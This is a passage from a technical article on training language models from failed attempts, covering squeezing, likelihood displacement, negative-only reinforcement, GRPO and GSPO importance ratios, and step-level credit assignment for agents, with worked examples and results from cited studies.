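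In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to check a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH problems. TOPR raised the checker's accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9% and cut its unreadable verdicts from 34.2% to 0.9%. A vote among 32 solutions, weighted by the trained checker's scores, chose the correct answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the untrained checker and 55.5% for a plain majority vote.

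A language model produced the training data in all these tests, so μ(τ) was available for every answer. In the iterated runs, μ(τ) was the model's own probability at the start of each round. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties when the data come from a different policy. For failures recorded from people, μ is unknown. A developer can substitute the model's own probabilities from before training, so that each failure's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model gives that failure less probability. These weights don't correct for who produced the data, but the objective is still bounded.

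## Where the removed probability goes

A recorded failure shows a policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. When training lowers the failure's probability, the total probability of other behaviours must rise by the same amount, because probabilities add up to one. The increase can go to a good alternative, a worse mistake or a stock phrase that the model then repeats, depending on the policy's existing probabilities and the weights that different behaviours share.

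### One step on three actions

With a softmax policy, a gradient step of size 1 that lowers log π(b) for a bad action b reduces that action's logit by 1 − π(b) and raises the logit of every other action j by π(j). The logit of the most probable alternative therefore rises the most.

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is bad. Penalising the third action changes the logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.093, 0.405 and 0.041, and dividing by their sum, 1.539, gives new probabilities of 0.710, 0.263 and 0.026. The second action loses probability even though only the third was penalised, and the first gains more than the third loses.

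For small steps, an action i other than b gains only if

π(i) > Σⱼ π(j)² − π(b)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.46 − 0.1 = 0.36, so the first action gains probability and the second loses it. The next table shows the result of one step on each action in turn. Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, starts at 0.898.

| Penalised action | First (was 0.6) | Second (was 0.3) | Third (was 0.1) | Entropy |
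|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 | 0.977 |
| Second | 0.808 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.620 |
| Third | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.690 |

Penalising the policy's most likely action spreads probability over the alternatives, while penalising an unlikely action concentrates it on the most likely one. This concentration continues even when the penalised action has almost no probability left. After three steps of penalising the third action, the probabilities are 0.885, 0.114 and 0.001, and after five they are 0.976, 0.024 and 0.00002. A penalty that fades as the action's probability falls moves the policy along the same path more slowly, so the second action keeps its probability for longer.

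### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a model where only the final layer is trainable, a training step that penalises one label always raises the probability of the most probable other label. If all labels start out equally probable, the others share the gain equally. More of the other labels lose probability when the distribution is more peaked and the penalised label is less probable. Preference training on a fixed dataset often meets both conditions, because pretrained language models have peaked distributions and give low probability to answers that a person or another model wrote.

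To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. Nearly all of these log-probabilities fell during preference optimisation.

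Ren and Sutherland recorded the most probable token at each position of the preferred answer to find out which tokens had gained probability. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). Fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90. Tokens chosen this way need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing concentration of probability on the most probable tokens could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

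Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, then run preference optimisation as usual. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable when training starts to penalise them. Before preference optimisation, this model did slightly worse than one fine-tuned in the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of it, the model won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

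*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that take images as well as text. It traces the problem to pairs in which the model already easily separates the rejected answer from the preferred one. The weight on these pairs shrinks, but often not enough to suppress the penalty.

The theorem covers only the negative half of a preference update. If the better and worse answers reach their differing tokens from the same state, the positive half lowers every other logit j by π(j) and the negative half raises it by π(j). These changes cancel, so the preferred token's logit rises and the rejected token's logit falls by the same amount. If the logits could move independently, the preferred token would have to gain probability. Squeezing can therefore begin only after the two texts diverge, and another explanation is needed if the preferred token loses probability at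 the point of divergence.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. They found it even when each answer was a single token, and they attribute it to shared weights. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden state, a vector representing the text so far, and the token's output vector. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". This also raises the logit of any other token whose output vector points in that direction.

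An invented example with one-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the output vectors are −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden state by +1 changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. Starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then become 0.51, 0.02 and 0.47. The margin between "No" and "Never" has improved by 1, but both have become less probable, and "Yes" has gained all the probability they lost.

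Razin and colleagues observed this in trained models. They ran preference optimisation on one prompt at a time, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants |
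| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants such as "yes" |

The last case is harmless, even though it has the steepest fall, because the probability moved to another form of the same word. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers.

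They then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused often, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals and a reward model chose between them. Preference optimisation lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Each model trained on its own answers, so collecting data from the current policy does not prevent displacement, although it helps against squeezing.

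Removing pairs that the model represents too similarly worked better. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each answer and compute

similarity = (sum for better) · (sum for worse) − ‖sum for better‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred answers fell further the higher the score. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, so pairs that look different to a reader can still cause it. The raw score tends to be higher when the worse answer is longer, so for filtering they used a version that corrects for length. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more did not. Adding a cloning loss prevented the loss as well, though filtering raised refusal rates further.

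### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that training a model on its failures alone can work well, although squeezing and displacement might suggest it would ruin the model. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems and trained it only to avoid the wrong ones, drawing new answers from the current model as training went on. In another run, they trained only on correct answers. They also compared these methods with PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem.

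The table gives the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
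| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong answers alone came within a point of PPO on single attempts at MATH and lost no accuracy at 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same gradient that produces squeezing, in which other tokens gain in proportion to their current probabilities. The effect differs here because training penalises the model's own mistakes, which are often high-probability tokens. Penalising a likely token spreads probability over the plausible alternatives, as in the first row of the three-action table. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Entropy on test problems stayed close to the original model's, whereas training on correct answers alone reduced it quickly.

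The unchanged 96.9% on MATH suggests that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding new ones. The 256-attempt results on AIME are less certain because the test has only 30 problems and the trained model solved just two more than the untrained one. Both models in the study came from the Qwen family, which has strong mathematical knowledge, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted method for models that already have such knowledge. If a model gave the right answer almost no probability, penalizing a wrong answer would mostly shift probability to other wrong answers.

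### Endpoint probing

Most training combines successes with failures, and a change in probability reflects both. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two with a method they call endpoint probing:

1. Complete a training run and have the final model answer held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints.
2. Return to an earlier checkpoint and compute the gradient of the cloning loss on the endpoints.
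3. At the same checkpoint, compute the gradient of the training loss, with one part for the terms that raise probabilities and another for the terms that lower them.
4. Take the dot product of each part with the endpoint gradient. A positive score means that this part of the update moves the model towards its final answers.

The gradients of the positive and negative parts add up to the gradient of the whole update, so their scores add too. If the whole update scores +2 and the positive part +5, the negative part must score −3. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of whole updates with the actual effect of one training step and found almost perfect agreement.

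| Training and prompts | Positive updates | Negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation | None | Towards the endpoints |
| Direct preference optimisation, familiar prompts | Towards | No clear effect |
| Direct preference optimisation, new kinds of prompt, early | Towards | Away |
| The same, late | Away | Towards |
| PPO and GRPO | Towards | Away |

The first row supports the claim of Zhu and colleagues that failures alone can steer a model in a consistent direction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because negative updates alone moved the model to those endpoints. In PPO and GRPO, where successes are also present, the negative updates worked against the movement towards the final answers. The total score for PPO was slightly below zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as exploration, in which penalties keep the model from settling too soon on the answers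 it currently favours.

Moving away from the endpoints is not necessarily harmful, since the final answers may be wrong. In direct preference optimisation, Wang and colleagues removed the negative updates early in training or the positive ones late, when each moved the model away from the endpoints. Both changes lowered the win rate. The two studies are compatible because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy after training on failures alone, which does not measure what failures contribute alongside successes.

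Wang and colleagues also varied the balance between positive and negative updates during training. For direct preference optimisation, they gradually shifted weight from the positive updates to the negative ones. For PPO and GRPO, they weakened or strengthened the negative updates on several schedules. Average scores over three runs were higher than with the standard method in every comparison, but the schedules differed between tasks, so developers cannot copy a ratio from these results.

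### When failed and successful attempts look alike

In one type of training, penalizing failed attempts at a task can also lower the probability of successful ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) studied language-model agents that do household tasks in a text simulation and shop on a simulated website. The agents' successful and failed attempts follow the same format and make similar tool calls, so the model represents them similarly and their gradients overlap.

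Suppose a program samples G attempts at one task. Let gⱼ be the gradient of attempt j's log-probability, Aⱼ its advantage, and cⱼ the average dot product of gⱼ with the gradients of all G attempts. A small training step changes the average log-probability of the group in proportion to

Σⱼ Aⱼ cⱼ

The advantages add up to zero, so the average would not change if all the cⱼ were equal. The average falls when the failures overlap more strongly with the group than the successes do. With two successes (A = 1, c = 1) and two failures (A = −1, c = 3), the sum of Aⱼcⱼ is 2 − 6 = −4.

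*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes two pairs of search-agent attempts that suggest how this happens. In one pair, the correct and incorrect attempts were almost indistinguishable to the model but received opposite updates. In the other, the correct attempt made one search and answered, while the incorrect attempt began with a long, improbable stretch of reasoning. A longer attempt contributes more terms to the gradient, and improbable tokens contribute larger ones. The problem also occurs outside agents. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that under GRPO the probability of correct answers often falls or barely rises.

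Squeezing lowers entropy, but the interference that Li and colleagues describe raises it. Once an agent has learned the required format, correctly formatted attempts are its most probable behaviour, and lowering their probability flattens the distribution. In their runs, entropy rose sharply, and agents repeated sentences and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. The flatter policy then produced more varied attempts, which overlapped less, and the probability of correct attempts recovered. As the policy concentrated on correct attempts again, the overlap returned and the cycle repeated.

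Li and colleagues added a loss that separates the internal representations of correct and incorrect attempts. The loss raised the success of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO by 2.8 percentage points on the household tasks and 3.1 on the shopping tasks. A Llama model whose training had collapsed to 0% success reached 79.7% with the loss. This recovery is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the two small gains.

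### What to check during training

Because a pairwise loss cannot detect a shift that both trajectories share, the margin can improve while the policy gets worse. Three measurements at each checkpoint reveal most of the problems described above:

- The average log-probabilities of the better and worse trajectories, as two separate curves, on a few hundred fixed pairs. Some of these pairs should come from outside the training set.
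- The policy's average entropy per token on its own samples, together with the log-probability of the most probable tokens along the better trajectories.
- Fresh samples for a fixed set of prompts, which the developer reads or scores for correctness, repetition, format and, where it matters, refusals.

No single curve is enough to show where the removed probability went. If the log-probability of a 200-token answer falls by 10, the probability of each token falls by only about 5% on average, and the model may have moved to another good wording. Entropy also falls in healthy training as a model learns a format, and Zhu and colleagues saw it fall when they trained only on correct answers.

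| Reading | Likely meaning | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Better rises, worse falls, samples improve | Training is working | None |
| Both fall, samples stay good | Benign displacement | None, but keep sampling |
| Both fall, samples contradict the preferred answers | Catastrophic displacement | Remove the most similar pairs, or add a cloning loss on the better trajectories |
| Both fall, entropy falls, the most probable tokens gain | Squeezing | Use the policy's own recent failures, clone both answers first, or use a penalty that fades |
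| Correct attempts fall, entropy rises, samples repeat or break format | Interference between similar attempts | Reduce the weight of failures, especially long ones, or separate their representations |
| Single attempts improve, many attempts find fewer solutions | Too much weight on successes | Reduce the weight of successes |

For outcome-based training, Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, propose another warning sign that a model is starting to lose all but one way of solving a problem. For each of the G attempts in a group, they take the gradient v of its log-probability with respect to the logits, then compute ‖Σv‖²/Σ‖v‖² over the group. The ratio is about 1 when the attempts are unrelated and G when they are identical. They calibrated their alarm threshold, 1.013, on two Qwen models before this training, so other models need their own calibration.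 In a GRPO run, the ratio crossed the threshold early, well before accuracy collapsed. A crossing is therefore a reason to save a checkpoint and sample more often, but it does not show when to stop training.

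## Dividing a trajectory's score among its steps

A label such as "success" or "failure" applies to a whole attempt, but training changes the probabilities of individual actions. The training program therefore has to turn one score into a weight for each step. The weights depend on how the calculation accounts for the attempt's length and whether all steps share the score equally.

### Sum or average

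Let A be the advantage of a whole attempt: its reward minus the average reward of attempts at the same task. The basic policy gradient multiplies each step's log-probability gradient by A and sums the results. Many programs for language models, including the original form of GRPO, divide this sum by the number of tokens, H, so each token has a weight of A/H.

Only the sum over tokens follows the gradient of the expected reward. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 100 tokens with probability 0.2, wrongly in 100 tokens with probability 0.4, and wrongly in 1,000 tokens with probability 0.4. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the advantages are +0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. If the first token decides which answer follows, the sum changes the logits of the three possible first tokens by +0.16, −0.08 and −0.08, so training discourages both wrong answers equally. Averaging over tokens instead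 changes them by +0.00146, −0.00109 and −0.00037. The logit for the long wrong answer then falls about a third as fast as the logit for the short one, so the failures that remain tend to be longer. Dividing the sum by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, avoids this because it scales every weight equally.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,096 mathematics problems and tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each. Training with the average was stable but reached lower accuracy than training with the sum. This evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, but it agrees with the calculation.

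### How importance ratios multiply

Length matters even more when a program reuses a batch of attempts for several updates. After the first update, the batch is off-policy, because a slightly older policy produced it. The importance ratio corrects for this, and for a whole attempt it is the product of the ratios at each step. If every action becomes 2% more probable, the product over 200 steps is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. The geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/H for an attempt of H steps, stays at 1.02 regardless of length.

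Real ratios vary from step to step. Suppose each one is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average ratio at each step is 1, and so is the average product. But after 200 steps, the product has a standard deviation of 2.5 and a median of 0.37. After 2,000 steps, the standard deviation is about 21,000 and the median is 0.00004. Nearly every attempt then has almost no influence on the update, and the average depends on attempts so rare that a batch is unlikely to contain one.

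*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of weighting a step. The table applies them to two 200-step attempts.

| Weight on step t | Every ratio is 1.02 | One ratio of 3 at step 100, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The step's own ratio | 1.02 | 3 at step 100, 1 elsewhere |
| Product over all steps | 52 at every step | 3 at every step |
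| Product up to step t | 1.02 at step 1, 7.2 at step 100, 52 at step 200 | 1 before step 100, 3 from there on |
| Geometric mean | 1.02 at every step | 1.0055 at every step |

The chance of reaching a state and acting there depends only on that action and the ones before it. The product of the new-to-old policy probability ratios up to step t is therefore an exact correction for that step's advantage. Later ratios average 1, so including them adds noise without correcting anything. The step's own ratio has low variance but doesn't correct for how much more or less often the new policy reaches the state. The geometric mean of the ratios also has low variance, but it replaces a correct weight of 52 with 1.02.

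Zhang, Ye and colleagues built a training method on the product of the ratios up to step t. They widened the product's permitted range in proportion to √t, because the standard deviation of its logarithm grows at that rate if the ratios are independent. With models of 4 and 14 billion parameters that used Python to solve mathematics problems, the method scored higher on average than GRPO and a rival based on the geometric mean. Their proof doesn't quite cover this experiment, because it requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to step t. The program instead gave every token the outcome of the whole attempt, and the older policy had chosen the rest of that attempt.

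### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

The rival method is Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in July 2025. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the ratio for a response y to a prompt x as

s = (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/H)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. The program samples several responses to each prompt and maximises PPO's clipped objective, with s as the ratio and an advantage A in place of the reward. Clipping therefore keeps or removes all the tokens of a response together. A is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token's log-probability gradient has the weight sA/H. In GRPO, the token's own ratio takes the place of s, so weights can differ widely within a response.

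Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that the correction for the change of policy should apply to the whole response, because the reward does. They also argue that GRPO's ratios cannot make this correction, because each is based on a single token sampled at its position, and that the resulting noise accumulates in long responses. The second argument is not decisive, because training averages over many tokens and responses, and the geometric mean of these ratios isn't an exact correction either.

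In the GSPO experiments, s could fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004 before clipping, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the single-token ratios in GRPO. The limits are narrow because averaging over a long response cancels most of the variation. With an upper limit of 1.0004, the probability of a 200-token response can rise by 8% before clipping, that of a 1,000-token response by 49%, and that of a 10,000-token response to 55 times its original value. In the second column of the table above, the single ratio of 3 gives s = 1.0055, which is enough to remove a successful 200-token response from the update. Because s stays so close to 1 for the responses that remain, it hardly changes their weights and mainly determines which responses are included in the update.

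The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached higher training rewards than GRPO and higher scores on mathematics and programming tests, even though it clipped about 100 times as large a share of the tokens.

The choice of experts in mixture-of-experts models explains part of this advantage. After a single update, about 10% of the experts the model selected for the same text had changed, which made single-token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's choice of experts, whereas GSPO did not need it. The case for GSPO is therefore strongest for these models.

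Developers still use GSPO, and *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, builds on it. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats an entire reasoning trace as one unit, without distinguishing between segments. Zheng, Liu and colleagues also describe a version that allows a different advantage for each token and is identical to GSPO when all the advantages are equal.

### When single-token ratios are accurate enough

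In December 2025, the Qwen team gave a justification for single-token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues write the ratio at step t as 1 + δₜ and multiply out:

∏ₜ (1 + δₜ) = 1 + Σₜ δₜ + terms such as δ₁δ₂

If every δ is small enough to ignore the last group of terms, the whole-response objective has the same gradient as an objective that weights each token by its own ratio. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the number of tokens as well as the size of δ. For 200 tokens with δ = 0.0002, the product is 1.0408 and the approximation is 1.04. For the same number of tokens with δ = 0.02, the product is 52 and the approximation is 5.

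The policies can differ because training has updated the weights since the model wrote the response. They can also differ because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. When Zheng, Lin and colleagues used each batch for one update, the basic policy gradient with single-token ratios was the most stable method. Without the correction for rounding differences, training collapsed quickly. With two or more updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and Routing Replay.

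These results weaken the claim that single-token ratios are unsound. They do not show that such ratios are better than GSPO, because the experiments did not include GSPO, and GSPO was meant partly to remove the need for Routing Replay.

It is hard to prove how close the policies have to be. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between the true gain in expected reward and the gain predicted by the token-level objective. The classical upper bound on this gap is H(H − 1)δ, where δ is now the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies at any token. For H = 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

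Li, Liu and colleagues derive tighter limits that reduce the figure to 8.2, or to 4.1 with additional measurements. Both still exceed the maximum reward, so they guarantee nothing at this divergence. If the total divergence over the response stayed the same, δ would have to be below about 0.0000015 for the first limit to fall below 1. These are worst-case limits, and training often succeeds without a guarantee. Because the limits depend on the largest divergence at any token, Li, Liu and colleagues propose dropping the whole response from the update if any token's divergence exceeds a threshold.

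### Five steps and one reward

These methods give every step of an attempt the same advantage, however they account for length, just as the pairwise losses give all steps the same weight. A good step in a failed attempt therefore counts as a failure.

Suppose a task requires five right decisions, and the policy makes each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The policy succeeds with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and fails with probability 0.672. It makes the right first decision and still fails with probability 0.8 − 0.328 = 0.472, so the first decision is right in 0.472/0.672 = 70% of failures.

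The rewards attached to the right action add up to 0.328 − 0.472 = −0.145 per attempt, which suggests that training would discourage it. But the wrong action's total is −0.2, even though the policy takes it in only a fifth of attempts. The softmax compares the two. The gradient with respect to the right action's logit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when the policy takes the right action and −0.8 when it takes the wrong one, so the average update is

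0.2 × (−0.145) + (−0.8) × (−0.2) = +0.131

Failures lower the right action, but lowering the wrong action raises it by more. Giving every step the same credit is therefore right on average but noisy. The table shows how many attempts are needed for the average update at one step to be twice its standard error. The expected update is +0.131 in every row.

| Credit for each step | Standard deviation of one update | Attempts needed |
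|---|---|---|
| The reward of the whole attempt | 0.378 | About 33 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 0.264 | About 16 |
| The step's exact advantage | 0.197 | About 9 |

Subtracting the average reward, which costs almost nothing, halves the number of attempts. Perfect knowledge of every step would nearly halve it again.

The gain from better credit is larger at steps where the choice doesn't matter. Suppose the attempt also includes a choice between two equally good wordings, which the policy makes at random. The exact advantage is zero, so there should be no update. Whole-attempt credit, even after subtracting the average reward, still pushes this choice in a random direction, with a standard deviation of 0.47. That is more than three times the useful signal at a step that matters. Long attempts contain many such choices, and because all steps share the same weights, the noise can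 also disturb the important decisions.

### The same rewards on recorded attempts

With fresh attempts, the totals change as the policy changes. If p is the probability of the right action at each of the five steps, the average update to that action's logit is 2p⁵(1 − p). This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, but it can be very small. At p = 0.4, only 1% of attempts succeed and the update is 0.012.

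On a fixed log, the totals stay as they were under the policy that produced it. If that policy had p = 0.8, training on its attempts with rewards of +1 and −1 maximises the following at each step:

J = −0.145 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

Both coefficients are negative, so J grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, and no policy maximises it. J is lowest at p = 0.145/0.345 = 0.42, so training moves a policy towards the right action if p starts above 0.42 and towards the wrong one if it starts below. The policy that made the recordings starts at 0.8, so it moves towards the right action. But a weaker model trained on the same log may start at 0.3 and learn the wrong action, even though 80% of the recordings show the right one at that step.

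Subtracting the average reward of −0.345 changes the totals to +0.131 for the right action and −0.131 for the wrong one. Training then moves the policy towards the right action from every starting point. The objective still has no maximum, so the failures also need a safeguard, such as a truncated importance ratio.

### Comparing groups of steps

Assigning credit in more detail requires evidence about what would have happened after a different action. The most direct method is to return to an intermediate state and finish the task from there several times. This takes a lot of computation, and a few completions give only a rough estimate. Suppose the policy would succeed 60% of the time after one action and 40% of the time after another. With five completions from each, the worse action scores higher in 17% of comparisons, and the two tie in another 20%.

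Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, reduce this problem by scoring groups of steps. Their method, hierarchical preference learning, first trains a model to imitate expert trajectories. It then splits each trajectory into groups, such as all the steps needed to fetch an apple from a fridge. From the start of each group, the model generates an alternative of the same length. The model then completes the task several times from the end of each version, and the average final reward is that version's score. Walking to the fridge has little value by itself, so a score for the whole group can be more informative than separate scores for its steps.

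The program makes all its attempts before preference training begins. Training then applies direct preference optimisation jointly to whole trajectories, groups of steps and single steps. The group comparisons start with short groups whose scores differ clearly, then expand to include longer groups and closer scores. Groups can have a fixed length, begin where the clone becomes uncertain, or follow divisions chosen by a language model such as GPT-4o.

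Grouping steps makes better use of a limited number of completions. If the expert's and the clone's 30-step trajectories are each split into groups of three, 100 completions allow five for each of the 20 groups. Scoring all 60 steps individually would leave fewer than two per step. Gao, Sun and colleagues report that the combined method did better than earlier ones on three agent benchmarks. However, each group still has one weight, so a useless step in a good group gets full credit.

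### Replacing a step and trying again

Another way to save computation is to look only for steps that could have changed the result. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start from an agent's failed attempts and proceed as follows:

1. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions.
2. A judge model scores the agent's action and the alternatives between 0 and 1.
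3. The program selects steps where the agent's action scored below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65.
4. It substitutes the alternative and lets the agent finish the task itself.
5. If the agent now succeeds, the alternative and the original action become a pair for direct preference optimisation.

The agent finishes the attempt itself, so the program keeps a replacement only if the agent then succeeds. The agent had 8 billion parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the stronger model and the judge. After up to two rounds, accuracy on 103 text-only questions from GAIA reached 49.5%, a relative improvement of 37% over supervised fine-tuning. On a second search benchmark, with 100 questions, the relative improvement was 26%. On both tests, the method beat every other training method in the comparison by at least five points, and it trained on only 16% of the steps.

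Five points is about five questions on tests of this size, although the figures are averages of three runs. The data also takes a lot of computation to produce, even though the agent trains on few steps. For a failed attempt of 20 steps, the stronger model has to write 100 alternatives and the judge has to score 120 actions before the agent retries anything.

A new attempt can also pass the check in step 4 by luck, even if the replacement action is no better than the original. In the five-step example, suppose the agent's only mistake was its fourth action, but the judge blames the second. Replacing the second action with another right one leaves three actions to repeat, and the agent gets all three right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. So about half of such mistaken diagnoses would pass the check. Repeating the attempt from the original action as well would reveal many of these cases, but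 would require more attempts.

### Scoring steps by rules

When successes are very rare, restarting from intermediate states may produce no useful comparisons. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts at several long tasks from a 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training. They found that 96.5% of the attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal because all its rewards are equal. Yet human annotators and a judge model found a useful sign, such as measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

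Zhang, Chen and colleagues turn these signs into rewards with rubrics, lists of conditions that a step may satisfy. A language model writes the lists for each type of task before training. During training, the program checks them against the environment's responses, so it doesn't have to run a judge model. Each list covers one of three kinds of condition:

- Evidence: the step revealed information relevant to the task.
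- Execution: the step completed something that the task requires.
- Invalidity: the environment could not carry out the action.

The first two earn positive credit and the third earns negative credit. One part of the reward counts a condition every time a step satisfies it, and another part counts it only the first time. If looking at the right shelf is worth 0.1, an agent that does so five times earns 0.5 from the first part but only 0.1 from the second, which limits the reward for needless repetition.

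With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method improved the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 6.0–12.6% over competing methods. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it improved the average score on search questions by 1.9–18.3%. However, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it completed 92.5% of the cleaning tasks, while a rival method completed 97.6%. In a group without any success, the rubrics are also the only source of credit, so nothing in that group can correct them if they describe progress badly.

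An environment's own messages can serve a similar purpose. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a step in ALFWorld a credit of −1 if the response is "Nothing happens" and +1 if it begins with a phrase such as "You open". The credit is lower still if several recent steps have brought no positive message. The method then multiplies the step's return by a weight that increases with this credit. If a failed attempt has a return of zero, the weight doesn't change it, so the method mainly separates useful steps from redundant ones within successful attempts.

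The table compares success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Huo, Xing and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.

| Method | Source of the credit for a step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A trained value model | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | The outcome of the whole attempt | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| GiGPO | Outcome and comparison with other attempts in the same state | 90.9% | 73.8% |
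| GraphGPO | A graph of the states in all attempts | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| Huo, Xing and colleagues | Outcome and the environment's messages | 95.3% | 75.9% |

All the methods that assign credit to individual steps, except PPO, beat GRPO on both tests. PPO estimates each step's advantage with a second network, yet it had the lowest success rates. Step-level credit can therefore be worse than uniform credit if the estimates are poor.

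### Deleting steps in hindsight

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a successful attempt as necessary or redundant. It removes a step, along with any later actions that become impossible without it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were redundant.

A step can be unnecessary even if deleting it makes the task fail. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, walks back and takes clothes from the cabinet. Both walks are unnecessary, but deleting only the walk back makes the task fail. The program handles this case by testing steps in order and omitting those it finds redundant from later tests. It cannot test steps that only gather information, because a replay repeats the later actions whether or not the agent had the information to choose them. Wen, Chen and colleagues label all such steps necessary, so the method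 does not detect needless searching.

Each successful attempt requires up to one replay per step. The replays need a simulator that can return to the same starting state, but they don't need a language model, because the actions are already known. To obtain labels before the agent succeeds often enough, Wen, Chen and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model produce about 2,000 successful attempts, then trained a classifier on the resulting labels. The attempts did not have to be efficient, since wasted steps supply examples of redundancy.

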